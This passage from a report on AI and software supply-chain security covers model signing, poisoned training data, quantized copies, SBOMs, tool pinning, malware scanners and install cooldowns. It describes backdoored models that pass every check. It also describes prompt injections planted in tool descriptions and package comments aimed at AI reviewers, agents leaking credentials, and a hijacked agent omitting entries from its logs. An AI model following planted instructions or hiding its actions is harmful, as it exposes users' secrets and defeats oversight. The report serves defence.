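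Kliukovkin proposes that KServe check the downloaded model against a hash in the server's configuration, or require a signature from an approved identity. A fixed hash catches any change to a known file, while a signature also lets the company accept a new release without first learning its hash. In his measurements, hashing the model as it arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass after the download added up to 53%. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the check. The proposal was still under review when he published it in July.

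### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose an honest developer trains a model on web pages that include a few hundred poisoned documents, enough to plant a simple backdoor. The developer keeps careful records, signs the model and publishes it.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Hashes | They match, because nobody changed the files after training |
| Signature and identity | Valid, because the real developer signed the model |
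| Public log | It contains the expected entry |
| Build record | It correctly names the training program and the dataset |
| Bill of materials | It correctly lists the dataset |
| Signed benchmark score | Accurate, because the benchmark doesn't contain the trigger |

A model can have a backdoor even if every record about it is true, because training infrastructure can work as intended on bad data. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, but that condition isn't sufficient when the data is bad. CoSAI is more careful, and notes that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

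Once somebody discovers that a dataset is poisoned, records that list training datasets by hash can be searched to find the other models trained on it. But users have to take the developer's word that the listed dataset was the one used. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient way to tie records of training data cryptographically to the resulting model.

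### Signed weights and the copy people run

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, which a third party has made from the developer's weights. The developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the quantized file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the quantization process and W is the original weights. θ is the recipe for rounding them, C is calibration data that shows which weights matter most, and M is the tokenizer and other parts. E is the environment, which includes the program's version, the compiler and the type of processor.

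If a user could repeat the process and get a file with the same hash, that would show that Q came from W. But a different E can produce a different file from the same inputs. For example, a compiler setting determines whether a computer works out a × b + c by rounding once at the end, or by rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. The difference in the result is tiny, but it can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights, and then the hashes no longer match.

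Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a suitable file. They found that an outsider could not reproduce any of these files exactly from the recorded information, because no repository recorded the full build environment. The GGUF format has no field for it, and only 19 model pages listed the version of the quantization program.

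The result shows that records are missing, not that the files are impossible to reproduce. In a trial with four repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. When the researchers supplied two missing details, the compiler setting and the exact rounding recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm ones. One compiler setting gave identical files on every platform they tested, with negligible loss of quality.

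Signing a quantized copy identifies its maker but doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the developer's weights. A user can check this by repeating the quantization exactly and comparing hashes. But if an attacker has prepared the original weights so that rounding activates hidden behaviour, the user will produce the same malicious file, and the hashes will match.

### What a bill of materials records about a model

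A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a product's components so that its owner can find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have extensions for AI:

| Subject | Typical fields | What is often missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Name, version, hash, licence, parent model | Any description of what the weights have learned beyond test results |
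| Training | Type of model, settings, preparation of the data | The parent model's settings and later training |
| Data | Origin, size, method of collection, known bias, personal information | A full list of sources, and individual documents |

SPDX has separate profiles for models and datasets. CycloneDX lists a model as a component and attaches a model card, a structured description of the model's design, training data and test results. Most fields about training are optional in both formats.

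When the insurance company fine-tunes a downloaded model, it can describe the documents it added but usually not the data behind the original model, because few developers publish that in full. Even the original developer may know only that a dataset came from a web crawl in a certain month. A component list entry that said this would be accurate but wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned pages in the dataset.

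In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain. According to IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*, the guidance has seven groups of fields: the SBOM itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The dataset fields include where the training data came from and whether it is sensitive. These fields add to the general requirements for software.

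Two months later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners changed the general requirements with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* reports that a list should now include indirect dependencies at every depth. Whoever writes the list should also distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. That distinction would be valuable for AI, because the insurer doesn't know what its model was trained on, while the original developer may know and prefer not to say.

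CISA added a field for a signature on the list of components. It added no fields specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 guidance for those. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that the signature helps to show that a list is genuine and unaltered. The minimum elements don't cover verifying that the list is accurate.

### Tools, run-time choices and remote servers

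A client can pin a tool in much the same way as a file. When the user approves an MCP server, the client puts each tool's name, description and parameters into a standard order, hashes the result and saves the hash. It repeats the calculation whenever the server sends its tool list, and asks for approval again if the hash has changed. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes MCPShield, which keeps hashes of server configurations in a lock file. The paper's own system, SkillFortify, does this for skills and adds the results of a security analysis.

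Pinning a tool's description would stop a publisher from changing the `add` tool's description to include the instruction to read an SSH key after users have approved it. It wouldn't help a user who approved the tool with the instruction already there. It also doesn't cover the tool's replies, which can carry instructions too but can't be pinned because they have to vary. Publishers often rewrite descriptions for innocent reasons, and if the client asks for approval of every corrected spelling mistake, users will soon approve changes without reading them.

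If an agent chooses components as it works, a list made before deployment can't include a library that the agent finds on a blog an hour later. The company instead needs a log of every tool call, installed package and retrieved page, including the version or hash and who approved it. The log should keep a copy of each web page, since a hash can't show what the page contained once its owner has changed it. The client should write the log, not the model, because a model under an attacker's influence could leave things out, as Codex did in NVIDIA's demonstration.

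Practice is far behind this. Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, report that ten practitioners at a meeting suggested giving agents their own identities and tracking their actions as part of the supply chain. Many of the practitioners were still unsure how to apply SLSA to ordinary software. The sample is small, but they came from companies that take software security seriously, so other companies are unlikely to be further ahead.

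Remote servers are the hardest to verify. A user can check the server's web address and pin its tool descriptions, and the operator can publish signed source code, but none of this shows that the server is running that code. A trusted execution environment, which is hardware that signs a statement of which program it has loaded, could help. The user's client could compare that statement with the hash of the published program. The operator would have to adopt such hardware and publish the code, and users would have to trust the chip's maker. Even then, the check would not show that the program is safe, and the program could fetch new instructions after it starts.

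### How often projects check

Publishers have started to sign models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF describes a signing prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub. Kliukovkin finds that companies still have to check those signatures manually when they download models to serve.

The best evidence about users comes from *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), by the team that studied developers' security discussions. The team started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged, mostly for file formats that can run code. They searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories.

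The study analyzed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests, to see how projects used the models. It converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and searched for structures that recurred around a model's name. This produced 195 distinct patterns. Some passed the name straight to a loading function, and others first checked a condition, such as whether a copy was already on the computer. None checked a hash or the model's origin.

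Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers frequently integrate vulnerable models without such checks. That is probably right, but their method can't measure how many projects do check. It identifies common patterns, so it could miss a precaution that only a few projects take. The researchers also simplified the graphs by removing most text values, probably including any commit hash that a developer gave the download function to pin a model. All the projects refer to flagged models, so their developers may be less careful than average.

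The study also examined how projects loaded the models and found that 553 of 554 relevant loading paths lacked the safeguard against the flaw in question. This count may be too high, because it includes code that calls PyTorch's loading function without specifying the restricted mode, and recent versions use that mode by default. The risk is clearer in 48 paths, which switched on an option that lets a model's repository run its own code.

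One flagged sentiment classifier in the study appears in 449 repositories. Hash checks wouldn't have protected these projects, because anyone who pinned the model would have kept receiving the same flagged file. A signature would only have confirmed who published it. The projects needed a warning when they loaded the model. Python and JavaScript developers have tools that compare their dependencies with lists of known flaws, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They suggest adding warnings to the few download functions that most AI libraries share.

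### Legal duties and official guidance

Two European Union laws will turn some of this into an obligation:

| Rule | Main requirement | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Manufacturers check third-party components and keep an SBOM | From 11 December 2027 |
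| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems resist attacks, including poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys |
| G7 and CISA guidance | Recommended contents of an SBOM | Voluntary |

An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, from their original start date of August 2026, The National Law Review reported in July.

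Article 15 is unusual in naming data poisoning and model poisoning. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate", but doesn't specify any. A signature could be one such measure against tampered files, but the poisoned model above shows that others are needed too. The article covers only high-risk systems, a narrower group than its wording suggests. The insurer's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a model that sets prices for life or health insurance would.

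The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software sold in the EU, requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) that lists at least the top-level dependencies. This is much less than CISA now recommends. LiteLLM is often installed as a dependency of an agent framework, so an SBOM that met the legal minimum could leave it out. Manufacturers also don't have to publish their SBOMs, so a customer may never see one.

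Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that the G7 guidance is voluntary, although IT-Administrator describes the G7 countries as wanting binding answers about what AI systems contain. A buyer can make the guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

Many components in an AI toolchain fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. It exempts people who share free software without a commercial purpose, including many people who write skills and MCP servers. It covers remote services mainly when they are part of a product and its manufacturer is responsible for them, so it probably doesn't cover an independent remote tool server. The duty of due diligence then falls on whoever builds these components into a product for sale, although only the operator of a remote server can see the code it runs.

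## Screening components and limiting the damage they can do

A valid signature doesn't show that a component's contents are safe, so somebody still has to inspect them. Registries and large companies mostly use automated checks for this, and how useful the resulting alerts are depends heavily on how rare malicious components are.

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, close to the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. A detector catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (both rates are illustrative). It produces 144 correct alerts and about 1,997 false ones, so about 7% of its alerts are correct. Catching every malicious skill would add 16 correct alerts. For half its alerts to be correct at the 90% detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of harmless skills.

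*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyPI introduced a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false alarms. The paper presents a detector with an adjustable threshold. Set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and produced an average of 2.48 correct alerts and 2.18 false ones a day. A multinational company used a much looser setting, 10%, on the 1,596 packages it had adopted, and got 1.24 false alarms a day. The company could tolerate the looser setting, which catches more malware, because it had far fewer packages to check.

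### Patterns, sandboxes and language models

| Method | Time per component | What it is good at finding | Main blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern matching | Usually under a second | Known malicious code, code that sends secrets out | Rewritten code, ordinary commands used for harm, plain English |
| Running it in a sandbox | Often a minute or more | What disguised code actually does | Triggers that don't fire during the test |
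| Review by a language model | From a few seconds to over a minute | Behaviour that doesn't fit the stated purpose | Very long projects, text written to mislead the model |

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner that checks skills without running their code, partly by matching text patterns. It caught 93% of the test skills that sent data out but none of the 11 that destroyed files, because those used the same commands as a legitimate clean-up script. It caught only five of 12 prompt injections.

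The scanner then checked the main instruction files of 138,133 public skills, at 142 a second, and flagged 2,414. The highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools. If 0.16% of these skills were malicious and the scanner caught 62% of them, as it did in the test, only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

Attackers can also rewrite code to avoid known patterns, for example by encoding a web address or calling a function in an unusual way. Montaruli and colleagues automated these changes and got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Training their own detector on rewritten malware made it 2.5 times as robust, but slightly worse at finding undisguised malware.

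Disguising malicious code helps an attacker less in a sandbox, where screeners can watch what the component does. With skills, however, the result also depends on the agent that runs them. When Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills with fake credentials, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credentials in one of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The models received different sets of skills, so these rates are not directly comparable. But a registry that tests skills with a cautious agent could approve one that harms users of a less cautious agent.

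A language model can judge what code is for, but it may not be able to read a whole project at once. In a pilot for *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a quarter of 250 malicious projects were too long for the model. The paper's tool finds calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or open network connections, traces the code leading to each one, and gives the model only those parts. It screened 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338, or about 0.3 cents each, and found 564 malicious ones that nobody had reported. The method is less suited to skills, because an attack written entirely in English has no function call to trace.

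Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillLite* that adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner raised detection of real malicious skills from 7% to 82%. It also raised the false-alarm rate from 4% to 26% and the scanning time per skill from 0.1 to 20 seconds. Their own scanner caught 74% with a 5% false-alarm rate. Even at those rates, scanning the registry of 100,000 skills would produce roughly 4,900 alerts, of which about 118 would be correct.

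Chen and colleagues suggest screening every skill with patterns and having a model review only the 2% or so that look suspicious, which would cut the cost to about a fiftieth. But the model never reviews the skills that the patterns miss, and in their test the patterns missed every skill that destroyed files.

Inspecting a skill at installation can't catch malware that is published later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script requires a package without specifying a version. When a reviewer checks the skill, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, which the script installs the next time it runs. Pinning the dependency to a specific version prevents this and takes almost no effort.

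### How Elastic's tool caught the Axios attack

Reviewing only what has changed since the last version is cheaper than reviewing a whole package. Desimone, in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes a tool that he built at the software company Elastic in one afternoon in March 2026, after the first LiteLLM attack. It works as follows:

1. It checks PyPI and npm for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages.
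2. It downloads the old and new versions without installing either, so none of their code runs.
3. It lists the differences and asks a language model whether they are malicious.
4. If the answer is yes, it sends an alert to Desimone.

Three days later, it flagged a new version of Axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million downloads a week. Attackers had taken over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. Their only malicious change to the package was a new dependency called plain-crypto-js, which installed malware through an install script.

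Desimone confirmed the alert, but his email to npm's security address bounced and npm's reporting form returned an error, so he posted his findings publicly. The tool didn't prevent an infection at Elastic, where other security software had already detected malware on one machine, but it helped the response team identify where the malware had come from.

The tool produced no false alarms in those three days, though Desimone warns that the sample was small. It checked dozens of releases an hour. At 30 an hour, it would have checked roughly 2,000 releases, and finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of about one a day, which would still be manageable.

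Comparing versions works well against attackers who steal publishing credentials, because they have to change a previously clean package. It misses packages that were malicious from their first version, such as those published under names that language models invented. Those packages would also rarely be among the 15,000 most downloaded.

### Malware that addresses its reviewer

An attacker who expects a language model to review a package can include text addressed to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* describes a package containing a sentence that told the reader to forget everything it knew and claimed the code was legitimate. The sentence had no function in the program.

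A later attacker tried to make the model refuse to analyse the code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of spyware whose code began with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons, along with fake system instructions. JavaScript ignores comments, so the malware ran normally, but a model might stop reading before it reached the malicious code. Pattern matching and behavioural checks still work on such files.

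The damage this does depends on how the scanner handles a refusal. If it raises an alert only when the model's verdict is "malicious", a refusal lets the package through. It is safer to hold the package until a person or another scanner has checked it. Desimone's tool also ran the model in a read-only mode, so an attacker who misled the model could get a wrong verdict but couldn't make it change anything.

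*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) points out that showing the model only the relevant code gives an attacker less room for misleading text. This would remove a comment at the top of a file, but perhaps not a misleading message inside the code under review. It is also hard to do with a skill, because the reviewer has to read all of the skill's instructions.

### Waiting before installing a new version

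Companies can rely less on scanners by waiting a few days before installing a new release, a practice developers call a cooldown. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced.

Waiting to install new releases works because defenders usually discover malicious releases of popular packages quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that it took about three hours to discover the malicious Axios versions. PyPI removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework in less than three hours, so a one-day wait would have been enough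 in those cases too. But reviews can't include attacks that nobody has noticed, so they probably make waiting look more effective than it is.

Before a waiting period became the default, few projects had set one. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had done so by the end of April 2026, most often choosing seven days. Almost a third of those were responding to a warning from a security-checking tool. The researchers stress that nobody has shown either three or seven days to be the best choice.

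A Dependabot delay covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer or coding agent that runs `pip install litellm` still gets the newest version. Paterson raises this problem in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. npm, pip and other package managers now have their own waiting periods, which can cover such commands.

Exceptions for trusted publishers are risky. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours but exempts Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, according to Nesbitt. An attacker who gained publishing rights to one of those companies' extensions, as someone did with Microsoft's package on PyPI, would face no delay.

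Waiting is also less useful when malicious code takes a long time to discover. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have protected anyone who installed them in the last two weeks. Waiting doesn't help with a remote MCP server, because the operator can change it without releasing a new version. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting also does little against malicious code that stays dormant.

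The main drawback is that security fixes can arrive late. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023) found that the average fix came out 1.17 days after disclosure, and that packages stayed vulnerable mainly because their maintainers were slow to adopt fixes. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from the delay. Some projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study went further and exempted particular packages, such as cryptographic libraries. These projects can get fixes for those packages sooner, but also any malicious releases.

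Paterson objects that waiting is free-riding, because it relies on other people installing the malware first. That is partly right, but tools such as Desimone's can find malicious releases without anyone installing them. If everyone waited, fewer victims would report attacks, so scanners would have to find more of them. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) suggests that maintainers of a few widely used packages could pin their dependencies and promptly review each update, which would also help others find malicious releases sooner.

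### Limiting what malicious code can reach

Some malicious components will get through screening, so companies also have to limit the damage. Eric Paulsen of Coder gave Help Net Security four recommendations after the attack on Microsoft's agent-framework: install packages from an internal mirror of approved versions, delete build machines after each job, use credentials that expire within an hour, and block outbound connections to unapproved addresses. The table includes a fifth measure for companies that use agents.

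| Measure | Attack it stops | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal mirror | Lookalike names, invented names and new releases that nobody has approved | A malicious package that the reviewer approves |
| Disposable build machines | Malware that stays behind to attack later jobs | Theft during the job itself |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen token days later | Use of the token while it is still valid |
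| Restricted outbound connections | Sending secrets to the attacker's server | Sending them through an approved website |
| Separate agents for reading and publishing | A stranger's text leading to a malicious release | A malicious dependency in the publishing job |

An internal mirror would have protected a company from the malicious agent-framework versions unless someone had approved them in the short time they were on PyPI. The main burden is staff time, because someone has to approve each new package and version. Developers may have to wait for that approval, and coding agents can no longer install packages without it.

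Disposable machines help only if nothing harmful passes from one job to the next, as it could have through Cline's build cache. Starting each job afresh also makes builds slower.

Short-lived credentials would have prevented the unauthorised Cline release, but they didn't stop LiteLLM's in October, which came from inside the pipeline.

Restricting network connections would have been particularly effective against the agent-framework malware, which sent everything it stole to webhook.site, a public service that few builds need to contact. It is less effective against a worm, because a job that publishes to npm must be able to reach npm, and the worm can use the same connection to publish itself. The restrictions also make an agent less useful if its work involves searching the web.

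### Keeping strangers' text away from publishing rights

A safer design than Cline's would have one agent read issues and choose from a fixed list of labels, and a separate job publish releases without reading anything from outsiders.

The separation fails if the first agent passes free text to the second. A summary of a malicious issue could repeat the attacker's instructions, and the second agent might follow them. The two agents need a check between them, such as a program that accepts only permitted labels or a person who approves each release. The drawback is that agents can no longer turn a bug report into a published fix on their own.

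Setting an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted has a similar drawback. Stricter separation makes an agent safer but leaves more tasks unfinished. The travel agent, for example, could read the blog about Berlin hotels without installing the library the blog recommends, but it also couldn't change its plan for a good reason, such as a notice that the conference had moved to another city.

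According to Chen and colleagues, the programs that load skills typically present a skill's text to the model as if the user had written it. They suggest labelling the text as third-party and giving it fewer privileges. Labels alone may not be enough, since some models in Schmotz and colleagues' tests followed planted instructions despite a written policy.

### What registries can do

A registry can protect users who have never configured anything. Paterson proposes an upload queue, in which a new release waits at the registry before anyone can install it. During that time, scanners could examine the release, the registry could show the public what had changed, and the project's maintainers would be notified. A maintainer whose token had been stolen could then stop the release before it reached users.

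Some package repositories already delay new releases. Packages for the Debian operating system normally wait two to ten days before moving from its "unstable" version to "testing". The Ruby community server gem.coop offers a version of its index that holds back new packages for 48 hours. A queue at npm or PyPI would need an exception for urgent security fixes. Attackers would try to use that exception, so someone at the registry would have to check each request.

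Verifying publishers would have helped users tell the fake OpenAI account on Hugging Face from the real one, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a genuine account.

Removing a malicious version quickly limits the number of victims only if the attacker also loses access. In the agent-framework attack, freezing the whole project until its owners had regained control would have prevented the second malicious version. Registries also need a reporting channel that works at any hour, as Desimone's experience with npm shows.

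Removing a malicious package from a registry doesn't remove the copies people have already installed. The registry often can't contact those users, because anyone can download a public package without an account, but it can publish the malicious version numbers so that package managers can warn them. GitHub's advisory database added more than 6,500 entries for malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day, so these warnings have to be automatic.

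### Who pays and who does the work

Automated screening has become cheap. The MalTotal study cost a few hundred dollars, and Montaruli and colleagues estimate that checking their detector's false alarms would take PyPI's staff a few minutes a day. Human review is harder to pay for, but Paterson notes that Microsoft owns npm and that the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, has corporate sponsors and received $1.5 million from Anthropic, partly for supply-chain security. He also suggests charging companies for faster review of urgent releases, while keeping the automatic checks for everyone.

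Maintainers still do most of the work of fixing problems. One developer or a small team maintains most npm packages, according to Datadog, and many maintainers are volunteers. They already receive many automated requests. Over about ten months, Dependabot proposed 95,516 updates to the 1,462 repositories in Tanaka and colleagues' study, an average of 65 per repository. A waiting period can reduce that number by skipping versions that are soon replaced.

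Language models make it easy to search other people's code for bugs, which adds to the workload of the people who check bug reports. *How AI Agents Expand the Software Supply Chain Attack Surface* (Gooding) summarises a talk by Feross Aboukhadijeh, the head of Socket, which covered the strain this puts on security teams. Volunteer maintainers have the same problem with fewer people. Suppose one report in five is correct and each takes an hour to check. A maintainer then spends five hours checking reports for every real bug, before starting to fix it, while the person who ran the model may have spent a few cents.

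Better models would produce fewer false reports, but correct reports also take time, because the maintainer has to write a fix, test it and release it. Whoever finds a bug can help by including a test that demonstrates it and a proposed fix, though the maintainer still has to review both. An overworked maintainer may also be more willing to accept help from a stranger. The attacker who planted a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 first spent a long time winning its maintainer's trust.
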